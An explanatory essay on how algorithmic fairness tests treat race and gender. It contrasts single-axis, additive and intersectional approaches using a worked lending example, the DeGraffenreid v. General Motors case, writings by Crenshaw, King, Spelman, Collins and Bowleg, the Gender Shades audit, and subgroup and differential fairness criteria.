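# Adding up oppressions in algorithmic fairness, and the case for treating race and gender as relations

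## How fairness tests represent race and gender

Algorithmic fairness is the field of computer science that studies whether automated decisions, such as those about loans, jobs or bail, treat some groups of people worse than others. Researchers usually start from a table of decisions in which race and gender are separate variables, and they compare outcomes between races or between men and women. Writers on intersectionality, a school of thought with roots in Black feminist legal scholarship, object that a Black woman's situation is not the sum of a Black person's disadvantage and a woman's. Some add that race and gender are social relations between people, so treating them as variables attached to one person misdescribes them.

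That complaint combines at least three separate ones, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. Distinguishing them requires some terms, most of which can be introduced with a single example.

### One row per applicant

Take a lender that uses an algorithm to approve or refuse personal loans. Behind the algorithm sits a table with one row per applicant, which might begin like this:

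| Applicant | Income | Account balance | Gender | Race | Approved | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35,000 | $7,000 | woman | Black | no | |
| 2 | $51,000 | $14,000 | man | white | yes | yes |
| 3 | $44,000 | $9,000 | woman | white | yes | no |
| 4 | $48,000 | $11,000 | man | Black | yes | yes |

The last column is blank for anyone the lender refused, since nobody can observe whether that person would have repaid.

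A *protected attribute* is a variable for which somebody runs a fairness test, in this case race or gender. (Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, prefer "marginalization attribute", and other writers say "sensitive attribute".) The algorithm may never use either attribute. US law forbids lenders to collect this information for anything but mortgages, so Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, had to use estimates when they audited about 80,000 loans from a large online platform. The platform had estimated each borrower's probable race with a standard method based on surnames and location, and probable gender from first names.

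Mortgage lenders report race and gender, and researchers who want real data often use those records, but they simplify them. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) covers 9,195 borrowers, all recorded as male or female, and uses gender as its only protected attribute. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) covers 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, all by Black or non-Hispanic white applicants, and uses race as its only protected attribute. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) keeps both columns in three widely used datasets but gives each column only two values, privileged and unprivileged. In one of those datasets, Black and Hispanic people share a code.

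Coding race and gender as columns in a table tacitly assumes that each person has one value in each column, and that someone can fill in the gender column without looking at the race column or at anyone else's row.

### Group fairness and the single-axis test

*Group fairness* is the requirement that some statistic be about equal across groups. Two versions matter most:

- *Approval-rate parity*: the lender approves the same share of applicants in every group.
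- *Error-rate parity*: the lender refuses the same share of people who would have repaid, and approves the same share of people who will default, in every group.

Approval-rate parity is also called demographic parity, statistical parity or independence, and error-rate parity is also called equalised odds or separation. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, lists both among the field's first constraints. Confusingly, Carey and Wu use "group fairness" for approval-rate parity alone. A lender can satisfy one kind of parity and fail the other. In Carey and Wu's example, a decision-maker approves applicants from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one group and at random in the other, so most of the mistakes fall on the second group.

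A *single-axis test* is a fairness test that looks at one protected attribute at a time. In the Wisconsin data, for example, lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants, so the Black approval rate was 0.72 times the white one. Coots and colleagues describe such ratios as the most common way to assess fairness in algorithmic lending, and a customary threshold is 0.8, after the "four-fifths rule" in US discrimination law. They also warn against reading much into the ratio, because approval rates can differ when creditworthiness does. A partial remedy is to compare only applicants with similar credit scores, an approach that *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) illustrates with loans. The legal weight of these statistics is also in dispute. The US consumer finance regulator now holds that the credit discrimination law covers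 only intentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, and two organisations have sued over the change, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

Single-axis testing is the norm well beyond lending. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, find that most fairness benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots, still audit one attribute at a time. Even careful work tends to give combinations of attributes less prominence. Coots and colleagues, for example, asked how profitable each group's loans were, reasoning that a lender who earns less from a group has given that group better terms for its risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans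 to men returned 8.3% against 9.1% for women. Their main chart shows race and gender separately, and the split by both appears in an appendix. The separate charts were not misleading about the direction of the gaps, but confirming this required the split, which showed that men's loans earned less than women's within each race too.

### The additive model

Suppose the lender approves 80% of white men, 70% of white women and 65% of Black men. What approval rate should we expect for Black women?

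The simplest answer comes from the *additive model*, in which each attribute adds a fixed amount to the outcome, whatever the person's other attributes:

Y = a + bG + cR

Y is the approval rate. G is 1 for women and 0 for men, and R is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white applicants. White men have zeros on both, so a is their approval rate, 80%. White women's rate is 10 points lower than white men's, so b is −10. Black men's rate is 15 points lower than white men's, so c is −15. Both penalties apply to Black women, so their predicted rate is 80 − 10 − 15 = 55%.

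The model assumes that the gender penalty is the same for every race and the race penalty is the same for both genders. If being a woman lowers a white applicant's score by 10 points, it also lowers a Black applicant's score by 10 points. Critics call this stacking oppressions, meaning that one penalty is added to the other and neither changes.

Now suppose that the lender's records show a true rate of 40%.

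| | Men | Women | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Black | 65% | 40% (additive prediction: 55%) | 25 points |
| Race gap | 15 points | 30 points | |

The *interaction* is the actual outcome for people with two attributes minus the outcome the additive model predicts for them. Here it is 40 − 55 = −15 points. Those 15 points can be described as an extra gender penalty for Black applicants or an extra race penalty for women, and the four rates support both descriptions equally. Measuring the interaction in ratios or odds instead of percentage points can lead to a different conclusion from the same table.

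A group can be the worst off even when the interaction is zero or positive. If the lender had approved exactly 55% of Black women, they would still have had the lowest rate of the four groups, with an interaction of zero. At 60% they would still have come last, with an interaction of *plus* 5. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that many audits of language models confuse being worst off with an interaction, because they report an intersectional bias whenever a combination fares worse than each of its parts alone.

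Their example is a model that rates fictional people for anxiety and depression. It rates women 3 points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims 4 points higher than Hindus on depression. A Muslim woman is then 5 points from a Hindu man (the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4). That is farther than either difference alone, so the usual rule flags her, even though the two effects only add. The researchers also built 150 artificial datasets with no interaction in them. The rule, combined with a standard kind of significance test, still flagged an average of 66 of 738 subgroups per dataset.

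### Testing separately is not adding

Critics often confuse testing race and gender one at a time with assuming that their effects add up. Both practices can be mistakes, but they are different mistakes.

Suppose the lender has equal numbers of white male, white female, Black male and Black female applicants. A single-axis test for gender compares the approval rates of men (72.5%) and women (55%), and a single-axis test for race compares those of white applicants (75%) and Black applicants (52.5%). Neither test measures the approval rate for Black women separately, and neither adds a gender penalty to a race penalty. The four averages are consistent with any approval rate for Black women from 10% to 60%, provided the other three groups' rates shift to match. A model can even pass both tests while it discriminates severely against Black women, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence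 (AI)* (2026) points out.

An auditor who has only the averages might estimate the missing rate for Black women by addition. Starting from the overall rate of 63.75%, the auditor would subtract 8.75 points because women fall that far below it and 11.25 because Black applicants do, which gives 43.75%. Rahul and colleagues set their baseline in essentially this way. Against that baseline the interaction is −3.75 points, whereas the comparison with white men gave −15. Both figures describe the same departure from addition. The first is only a quarter as large because the averages for women and for Black applicants already include the low rate of Black women. Anyone who compares interactions across studies needs to check which baseline the researchers used.

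Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, distinguish multiple from intersectional discrimination. Their example is a non-white woman whom a bank has refused a loan. She suffers *multiple* discrimination if separate tests show discrimination against her as a woman and as a non-white person. She suffers *intersectional* discrimination if a single test shows discrimination against her as a non-white woman. For this test, they add a column that is 1 only for people with both attributes. In their experiments, the combined test detected discrimination that the separate tests did not. They note that this matters in court because EU law recognises only multiple discrimination.

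Neither definition contains a sum. The combined test does not measure an interaction either, since a lender could fail it even if its two penalties simply added up. The test corrects the failure to look at Black women, but it does not show whether their treatment differs from what the treatment of the other groups would predict. A researcher can also use the additive model without believing it. Rahul and colleagues fit one across six attributes to see where people depart from it.

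### Wrong size, different kind, inseparable parts

Intersectionality is a framework for understanding how race, gender, class and other social positions combine in people's lives. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw set it out in 1989. Its central thesis is that the combination produces forms of disadvantage that neither a single position nor the sum of the positions explains.

That thesis covers three claims. The mildest is that the sum gets the size of the combined effect wrong. The additive model predicts 55%, but the true figure is 40%. Crenshaw's phrase that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism" can be read this way. Rahul and colleagues turn this reading into a measurement, though they call it a working definition rather than the theory's own. Anyone with the table can check the claim, provided there are enough applicants in each group and agreement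 on a scale. The answer may well differ between lenders.

Another claim is that the sum misses a *different kind* of harm. Suppose the lender approves 55% of Black women, as the additive model predicts, but requires a co-signer only from them. The table of approval rates shows no interaction, so it misses this harm. An auditor who also recorded co-signer requirements would find a rate of 100% for Black women and 0% for every other group, while the additive model predicts 0% for Black women. Some harms of a different kind can therefore be measured as differences in size once someone records the right outcome, but it is much less clear whether all of them can.

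Rahul and colleagues face a version of this problem in their own data, where a language model gives each fictional person nine scores, so a combination can depart from the sum in many directions. They take intersectionality theory to be about departures at right angles to the sum, in which the combination does something that neither part does. They planted interactions of a known, modest size in artificial data and ran the usual "worse than each part" rule with a repaired significance test. The rule detected 43% of the interactions that pushed people further along the line of the sum, and none of those at right angles. Their own measure detected 53% of the right-angled interactions, but it can detect only harms that show up in the nine scores.

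The most radical claim is that the parts are *inseparable*. On this view, white and Black women do not share a 10-point gender penalty to which a race penalty could be added, because what it means for others to treat someone as a woman already depends on her race. This is an objection to the variables G and R in Y = a + bG + cR, rather than to adding them. A true rate of exactly 55% would not refute the claim, since the numbers could happen to add up even if the things behind them were not distinct. A true rate of 40% would not prove it either, because the effects of distinct things do not always add up. Smoking and asbestos, for example, are distinct, but together they raise the risk of lung cancer by more than the sum of their separate effects.

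## The argument that oppressions do not add up

### The General Motors case

Much of the argument goes back to a lawsuit over layoffs at a General Motors (GM) car plant in St. Louis. Until 1970, GM kept women off almost all assembly-line work there. Some women worked in the "cushion room", where GM made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), counted one Black woman on the payroll before 1970, a janitor. GM partly blamed Missouri laws that barred women from working more than nine hours a day or near moving machinery. It began to disregard those laws in about May 1970, and hired 6 Black women for production that year, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 Black women made up under 2% of the workforce, in a metropolitan area where they were nearly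 22% of the population.

When a recession came, GM's union contract required it to lay off the most recently hired workers first. In January 1974 the layoffs reached workers hired as far back as May 1968, and about a quarter of the workforce lost their jobs. Every Black woman in production was laid off, and the only Black woman who stayed was the janitor. The seniority rule mentioned neither race nor gender, but it harmed Black women because they had almost no chance of being hired before 1970.

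Five of the women sued on behalf of Black women at the plant, mainly under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids job discrimination by race or sex. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), Judge Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused to hear a claim on behalf of Black women specifically. He held that the women could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both", because a combination would give them a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) quotes his warning that allowing such claims could create new protected classes governed only by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

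He then rejected the sex claim, partly because GM had hired women before Title VII took effect. Those women were white. Some retellings add that he rejected the race claim because GM employed Black men, but he did not. He thought the race claim viable and wanted to merge it with another suit over race discrimination at GM. When the judge in that suit refused, he dismissed the whole case. Merging would have created a problem of its own, since any Black men hired before May 1968 had kept their jobs. Counting them together with the women would have made the layoffs look milder for Black workers as a group. (The other suit partly succeeded, but according to Crenshaw it never dealt with the seniority system.)

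The judge made the mistake of using a single-axis test. He looked for harm to women in general and took the hiring of white women as evidence that Black women had not been harmed. He never added a race penalty to a gender penalty, so the case is poor evidence about the effects of adding them.

Recognising Black women as a class might not have won them their jobs back either. The appeals court distanced itself from Wangelin's reasoning but upheld part of the result because of two new Supreme Court decisions, which protected genuine seniority systems even when those systems carried forward the effects of past discrimination.

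### Crenshaw's four patterns

Crenshaw set the GM case beside two others in which the courts made the opposite mistake. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions. The court would not let her represent all women, because she had complained of discrimination only as a Black woman, so she could use only statistics on Black women. Black women held between 0% and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts, against 70% to 77% for white men, but the numbers were so small that promoting two more Black women would have produced the expected share, and the court found no proof of discrimination. In *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women did prove race discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant, but the court limited the remedy to Black women because it found that their interests conflicted with Black men's.

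So one court treated Black women as interchangeable with white women, while others treated them as too different to speak for anybody else. Crenshaw admits that it looks inconsistent to complain about both. Her answer is that discrimination can reach Black women by several routes, as cars can enter a road junction from several directions. She lists four, which a lender could illustrate as follows:

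- *Discrimination like that against white women.* The lender discounts part-time earnings, which costs women of every race about the same.
- *Discrimination like that against Black men.* The lender marks down certain neighbourhoods, which costs Black applicants of both genders about the same.
- *Double discrimination.* The lender does both, and Black women bear both costs.
- *Discrimination as Black women.* The lender demands a co-signer from Black women and from nobody else.

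Only the co-signer rule is a problem for the additive model. The first two patterns are sums in which one penalty is zero, and double discrimination is the case the model was made to describe. Crenshaw says that Black women "often" experience double discrimination and "sometimes" experience the distinctive kind. Her article also uses an additive image, a basement in which disadvantaged people stand on one another's shoulders, with those who have every disadvantage at the bottom and those who have just one touching the ceiling.

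Her phrase "greater than the sum" makes sense as a remark about Black women's situation as a whole, which includes the distinctive pattern as well as the others. If it were a rule about every case, it would contradict her own list.

Even double discrimination need not add up exactly in percentage points. Suppose a lender would refuse 10% of applicants under the earnings rule alone and 20% under the neighbourhood rule alone, and the two rules operate independently. Under both rules, the lender refuses 28%, not 30%, because applicants who fail both are counted only once. Neither rule uses the combination of race and gender, yet the refusal rate is two points below the sum, a difference in Black women's favour. Finding an interaction in an audit therefore does not by itself show distinctive treatment.

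### Double jeopardy and multiplication

Crenshaw coined the word "intersectionality", but the idea is older. Smith (2013) notes that Black women had described the combination of race, class and gender oppression since the time of slavery, under names such as "interlocking oppressions" and "triple jeopardy". In an influential 1977 statement, the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists in Boston, described a racial-sexual oppression that was neither purely racial nor purely sexual, such as white men's use of rape against Black women as a weapon of political repression. They wrote that they found it hard to separate race, class and sex oppression because they usually experienced them all at once.

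In *Multiple Jeopardy, Multiple Consciousness*, the sociologist Deborah King (1988) made the most direct argument against adding up oppressions. She starts from "double jeopardy", the activist Frances Beale's term for the racism and sexism that Black women face, which others extended to "triple jeopardy" by including class. King objects that most people who use these terms add the jeopardies together, as if each had a direct and independent effect. She thinks this encourages people to argue pointlessly about which oppression contributes most, and to propose dealing with that one alone. She prefers to describe racism, sexism and classism as interdependent systems of control whose effects multiply.

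King illustrates her view with census figures. The table below gives some of them, along with the figures for Black women that addition and multiplication would predict from the other three groups.

| US median income | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Addition predicts | Multiplication predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 15 or older, 1984 | $16,467 | $9,448 | $6,949 | $6,164 | −$70 | $3,987 |
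| No high-school diploma, 1979 | $9,525 | $6,823 | $3,961 | $3,618 | $1,259 | $2,837 |
| Bachelor's degree, 1979 | $19,783 | $14,131 | $9,134 | $10,692 | $3,482 | $6,524 |

Addition fails badly here. In 1984 white women's median income was $9,518 below white men's and Black men's was $7,019 below, and taking away both amounts leaves Black women with less than nothing. But the error runs the opposite way from what "greater than the sum" suggests, since Black women's actual income was far higher than the prediction. It was also higher than multiplication predicts, in these rows and at every other level of education that King reports. Among graduates, Black women had higher incomes than white women. (These are incomes, not wages for the same work, so differences in hours probably account for part of the pattern.)

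King notices the reversal among graduates and takes it as evidence that the weight of race, gender and class varies with the circumstances. That is a reasonable conclusion, but it is not multiplication. Multiplying means that each attribute takes away a fixed *share* of the outcome, whatever the person's other attributes:

Y = a × g × r

In the 1984 figures, a is white men's income, g is 0.42 (white women's income as a share of white men's) and r is 0.57 (the same for Black men). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

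log Y = log a + log g + log r

which is the additive model again, with log income in place of income. The gender effect is still the same for every race. Anyone who objected to the sum because it treats the two effects as independent should object to the product for the same reason.

Multiplying does not reliably predict a worse outcome than adding, either. For the lender's Black women applicants, addition predicted an approval rate of 55%. Multiplying the other three groups' approval rates (80%, 70% and 65%) in King's way predicts 56.9%, which is slightly better for them. Multiplying the *refusal* rates (20%, 30% and 35%) in the same way predicts a refusal rate of 52.5%, and so an approval rate of 47.5%, which is much worse.

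King probably did not intend the arithmetic so literally. She also calls her model "interactive", and her main historical example describes a different kind of harm. Enslaved Black women did the same forced labour as Black men and suffered the same floggings, but slaveholders also raped them, and the children they bore added to the slaveholders' wealth. King argues that this exploitation also differed from the sexual oppression of white women, because it could exist only together with racial and economic domination. Multiplying two penalties does not describe this harm, and her argument about it holds whether or not the income penalties multiply.

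### Detachable parts and interlocking systems

In *Inessential Woman*, the philosopher Elizabeth Spelman (1988) argues against feminists who treat the situation of white middle-class women as the situation of women in general. Kong (2022), in *Intersectional Feminist Theory as a Non-Ideal Theory*, explains that Spelman compares the view she opposes to a necklace of pop-beads, toy beads that snap together and apart. On that view, a person has a gender bead, a race bead and a class bead, and each keeps its shape whatever it is attached to. All women then have the same gender bead and differ only in their other beads. Spelman denies that anyone has such a gender bead. In her view, a Black woman carries a different burden from a white woman, rather than the same burden plus another.

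Part of her evidence is about how people write. Crenshaw quotes Spelman's discussion of an article on "Blacks and women" in the military, in which it becomes clear that "women" means white women once the article mentions Black women. This is good evidence that writers have a habit of overlooking Black women, but it doesn't show that gender has no common core, since a careless writer could overlook Black women even if all women shared one.

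Some critics think the word "intersectionality" encourages the same mistake. Public Seminar's *capitalism and the problem of intersectionality* (2015) objects that the word suggests separate identities that happen to cross, so that a working-class Black lesbian's life is treated as a sum of four items. The objection has some force against Crenshaw's traffic comparison, because roads exist separately before they meet.

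If Black and white women share no separate gender component, however, it is hard to say what they have in common as women. The philosopher Naomi Zack argued in 2005 that intersectionality turns each combination of race and class into its own gender, and that white feminists can then leave Black women's problems to Black women. Kong replies that this follows only if each identity is fixed. She gives the example of being Asian American, which can bring a "model minority" stereotype, hostility during the Covid pandemic, or solidarity with Black feminists, depending on the circumstances. Her reply shows that groups need not be isolated from each other, but anyone running a fairness test still has to decide which groups' approval rates to compare.

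The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins moved the argument from persons to institutions. In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990) she proposed replacing additive models of oppression with interlocking ones, in which each system of oppression depends on the others to function. She calls the overall organisation of power a "matrix of domination". Gale's *Feminist Perspectives on the Philosophy of Race* applies this idea to the case of Anita Hill, the Black law professor who accused the Supreme Court nominee Clarence Thomas of sexual harassment in 1991. Racism and sexism together made her experience unlike a white woman's or a Black man's. The matrix also directs attention to the institutional practices used to undermine her credibility.

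Collins's claim is easy to confuse with Spelman's. A heart and lungs need each other to function, but they are still separate organs, and a surgeon can replace one without the other. If racism and sexism sustain each other in that way, weakening one should also change the other. This would be a serious difficulty for estimating their effects separately, but it would not make them one thing.

The political scientist Ange-Marie Hancock offered a more neutral way to sort such views in *When Multiplication Doesn't Equal Quick Addition* (2007). She distinguishes three approaches to research:

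- The *unitary* approach studies one category, such as gender, and treats it as the most important.
- The *multiple* approach studies several categories and gives them equal weight, but the researcher fixes the relation between them in advance and treats each as static.
- The *intersectional* approach also studies several, but treats the relation between them as an open empirical question and the categories themselves as changeable products of both individuals and institutions.

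In Hancock's scheme, a researcher who assumes that the effects of race and gender add or multiply is taking the multiple approach. If the relation between race and gender is an open question, a study could legitimately find that their effects add up in some setting. Defenders of intersectionality rarely stress this consequence.

### Bowleg's interviews

The psychologist Lisa Bowleg brought the dispute into research methods by criticising her own work. *When Black + lesbian + woman ≠ Black lesbian woman* (Bowleg, 2008) looks back at two of her studies of stress and resilience among Black lesbians, one in southern California and one in Washington, DC. Her team designed both around triple jeopardy and, by her own account, knew almost nothing about intersectionality at the time.

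In the Washington study, the interviewers mentioned that some people saw themselves as Black first and gay second, some saw themselves the other way round, and some could not rank the two. They then asked each woman whether she ranked her own identities. Many did. Maggie, aged 27, first said she didn't think she could, then put being gay first, because she felt it exposed her to the most discrimination, and being Black second. Karen, aged 36, refused and said she was all of them. Another question asked the women to describe their lives to an imagined visitor from another planet, first as a Black person, then as a woman, then as a lesbian, and finally as a Black lesbian woman. Karen suggested combining the questions.

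Bowleg thinks a different question in the California study worked better, one about the everyday challenges the women faced in terms of their "race, gender and/or sexual orientation". Nancy, aged 44, answered that people discredited her because she was a Black lesbian who walked with a cane. But Leslie, aged 48, discussed race, sexuality and gender separately. She connected race with the police and shop security guards, and her sexuality with work and close relationships. She said that being a woman was much like her sexuality in this respect.

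Bowleg's remedy is to remove every hint of addition from the wording of her questions. She would now ask about the challenges a participant faces "as a Black lesbian woman", without the "and/or", and invite her to bring up anything else that matters, as Nancy did with her disability. Surveys were harder to fix. Her team had asked the women to rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that racism was a much more serious issue in their lives than sexism. She came to regard this question as farcical but could not think of a good replacement, and she doubted that the assumptions behind most quantitative research were compatible with intersectionality. But Misra, Curington and Green (2020), in *Methods of intersectional research*, hold that quantitative studies can be intersectional too, and the philosophers Bright, Malinsky and Thompson have replied to Bowleg that causal models can express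 and test many intersectional claims.

Her interviews suggest that a question can steer people towards ranking themselves. They are weaker evidence about whether the parts of a person's life can be separated, because Bowleg did not assign the wordings at random, and two women answered the same question in opposite ways. The new wording is also leading, since it implies that being Black, a lesbian and a woman belong together, just as the old wording implied that they could be separated. Leslie might have found it harder to say, in response to the new wording, that her trouble with the police was about race. A fairer test would give each wording to a random half of the participants.

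### What could settle each claim

These writers often move between the three claims within a few pages, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | What is in dispute | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The sum has the wrong size | Whether Black women's outcomes match the prediction from the other groups | Outcomes for all four groups, on an agreed scale |
| The harm is of a different kind | Whether Black women suffer something that nobody has recorded | Interviews, case histories and new columns in the table |
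| The parts are inseparable | Whether a person's gender is something distinct from her race | Arguments about what race and gender are |

The claim about *wrong size* is empirical, and the direction of the error varies. Black women's incomes in King's data are higher than addition predicts, while their approval rates from the invented lender are lower. Present-day measurements also differ from addition in both directions.

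The size of a group's departure from the additive prediction can be a bad guide to how much stands in the group's way. King recalls the campaigns for the vote after the Civil War, when activists argued over whether Black men or white women should have it first. If a group scores 1 when its members could vote and 0 when they could not, white men score 1 and the other three groups score 0. Subtracting one point for race and one for sex predicts −1 for Black women, so their actual score of 0 is one point better than the sum. Yet Black women faced two bars, and lifting only one would have enfranchised Black men or white women but not Black women. Nobody could learn this from the four scores, because a group scores 0 whether one rule bars it or two.

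The claim about a *different kind* of harm is easier to confirm than to refute. One clear example, such as the sexual exploitation that King describes, confirms it, but a table that shows no interaction may simply leave out the relevant measure. The measures it includes may reflect one group's experience. Crenshaw points out that feminists often describe women as stereotyped as passive and dependent, although people do not see Black women that way. A survey of that stereotype alone would make Black women look better off than white women. It would miss what King describes, which is that researchers and commentators treated Black women's self-sufficiency as a pathology and a threat to the family. Interviews like Bowleg's can reveal what else to measure, including benefits. Bowleg's later study of Black gay and bisexual men, *Once You've Blended the Cake, You Can't Take the Parts Back*, found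 that some of them valued the freedom of being outsiders.

Even a different kind of harm that falls only on Black women does not make the parts inseparable. The lender could write its co-signer rule as one line of code that demands a co-signer if the gender column is "woman" and the race column is "Black". Only Black women would need a co-signer under this rule, yet it uses two separate variables joined by "and".

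That leaves the metaphysical claim, that the parts are *inseparable*. Much of what people offer in its support concerns something else. Crenshaw writes that after a crash it may be impossible to tell from the skid marks which driver was responsible, but this is a problem of knowledge, since there were still two cars. The cake in the title of Bowleg's later study is a similar case. Nobody can take the sugar back out of a cake, but a baker can make another with less sugar and compare the two. Statisticians likewise compare different people, and don't need to separate the parts of any one person. The metaphysical claim would block that comparison only if what counted as sugar already depended on the flour, so that the second cake could not even be described. Some philosophers defend a view of this sort, on which race and gender consist in relations between people.

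The view has to be consistent with Crenshaw's observation that Black women sometimes face discrimination much like that against white women. The simplest explanation of this similarity is a shared gender penalty, which the view denies. A defender can answer that two kinds of discrimination can be similar without sharing a part, just as two melodies can resemble each other without having a note in common. If so, the gender coefficient in an additive model could still summarise how women's outcomes compare with men's, but it would not measure a single penalty that applies to every woman.

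## Testing every combination of attributes

The most direct response to the General Motors case is to consider race and gender together, which the district court refused to do. An auditor keeps race and gender as columns in the table, crosses them, and runs the fairness test on every *intersectional subgroup*, meaning the people who share a given combination of protected attributes, such as Black women.

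Testing every combination of attributes is useful partly because it needs no theory of what race and gender are, and no assumption about how their effects combine. If a lender approves 80% of white men and 40% of Black women, the auditor sees the gap whether or not adding the separate effects of race and gender would have predicted it. A company can also act on this result more easily than on a general complaint about interlocking systems.

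### Gender Shades

The approach owes much of its influence to *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female.

The researchers could not rely on existing collections of faces. IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, included only about 22 darker-skinned women (4.4%). So they collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and a wide range of skin colours between them. About 270 were darker-skinned women. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale, which the researchers split into "lighter" and "darker" halves. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries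 and people in the same category can look very different.

| Share misclassified | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

Single-axis tests would have revealed some of the problem, since all three programs did worse on women than on men and worse on darker faces than on lighter ones. But they would have hidden large differences within each group. Microsoft's error rate for women as a whole was about 11%, which was far from the rate for either lighter-skinned or darker-skinned women. Face++ did marginally better on darker men than on lighter men, so anyone who checked skin colour among men alone would have found nothing wrong. Adding the separate effects of gender and skin colour predicts error rates for darker women of 7.7% at Microsoft,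 5.9% at Face++ and 18.8% at IBM, all far too low.

The audited companies improved quickly. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit later in 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. It was about 31% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, which were not in the original audit. The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that publishing the subgroup figures made a difference. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the gender-guessing feature, a remedy that no comparison of error rates would have suggested.

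### Passing every single-axis test

A program can do much worse than these three and still pass every single-axis test. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, adapted here to lending. A lender has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women as applicants. It approves every Black man and every white woman, and refuses everybody else.

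| Approval rate | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Men and women have the same approval rate, and so do Black and white applicants. Yet every one of the four subgroups is 50 points away from the overall rate, which is as far as it could be. If good borrowers are equally common in all four groups, the lender passes the single-axis tests for error-rate parity too. (The additive model would predict an approval rate of 200% for Black women.)

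Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to fix a result. No lender would write such a rule on purpose, but the researchers found that standard machine-learning methods produced similar violations on real data.

No lender that makes mistakes can treat every conceivable group equally, because the people it wrongly refused are themselves a group, and its error rate for them is 100%. A workable fairness criterion therefore has to specify which groups count. Kearns and colleagues allow a very large, even infinite, family of groups, provided that fairly simple rules about protected attributes define them.

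### Three criteria for many groups

Their own criterion, *subgroup fairness*, compares each group's approval rate with the overall rate and multiplies the gap by the group's share of applicants:

share of applicants in g × |overall approval rate − approval rate in g| ≤ γ

The lender passes if this holds for every group g on the list, where γ (gamma) is the largest weighted gap the auditor will tolerate. In the example from earlier sections, the lender approves 80% of white men, 70% of white women, 65% of Black men and 40% of Black women, with equal numbers of applicants in each group. The overall rate is 63.75%, so the weighted gap for Black women is 0.25 × 0.2375, or about 0.059. No other group has a larger gap, so the lender passes only if γ is at least that large.

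The weight is there to limit the effect of sampling error. A small sample gives a poor estimate of a small group's approval rate, but multiplying the gap by the group's share shrinks the error too. The amount of data an auditor needs therefore grows roughly with the number of attributes rather than the far larger number of subgroups.

Weighting the gap by group size has a serious moral flaw, because a lender can refuse everyone in a small group and still pass. Suppose the overall approval rate is still 63.75%, but Black women make up 1% of applicants and the lender refuses every Black woman who applies. The weighted gap is 0.01 × 0.6375, or about 0.006, so the lender passes at γ = 0.01.

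Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object to exactly this. They think a definition that takes its name from intersectionality should protect minorities, who are often the people most exposed to discrimination. Their alternative, *differential fairness*, leaves group size out and limits the ratio between any two subgroups:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | s) / P(y | t) ≤ e^ε

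Here s and t are any two combinations of protected attributes, y is any outcome, and ε (epsilon) measures unfairness, with zero meaning perfect equality. For the lender, the largest ratio between approval rates is 80/40 = 2. Refusal is also an outcome, and Black women's refusal rate of 60% is three times white men's 20%. The larger ratio determines ε, which is therefore the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of about 0.22, though it covers only the favourable outcome. The lender who approves only Black men and white women has an infinite ε.

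Protecting the subgroups also protects the larger groups that contain them. Women's refusal rate is a weighted average of white women's and Black women's rates, so it lies between the two, and the ratio between women and men can't exceed the worst ratio between subgroups. For the lender, the ratio between women and men is 45/27.5, or about 1.6. Testing every full combination therefore makes separate tests for race and gender unnecessary, but the gerrymandering example shows that passing the separate tests doesn't guarantee that the subgroups are protected.

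Differential fairness has the opposite weakness to subgroup fairness. A single tiny subgroup can set ε for the whole system. If the lender happens to refuse all five members of such a group, ε is infinite. Foulds and colleagues reduce this effect by adding a small imaginary count to every group, but with many attributes these counts can determine the result.

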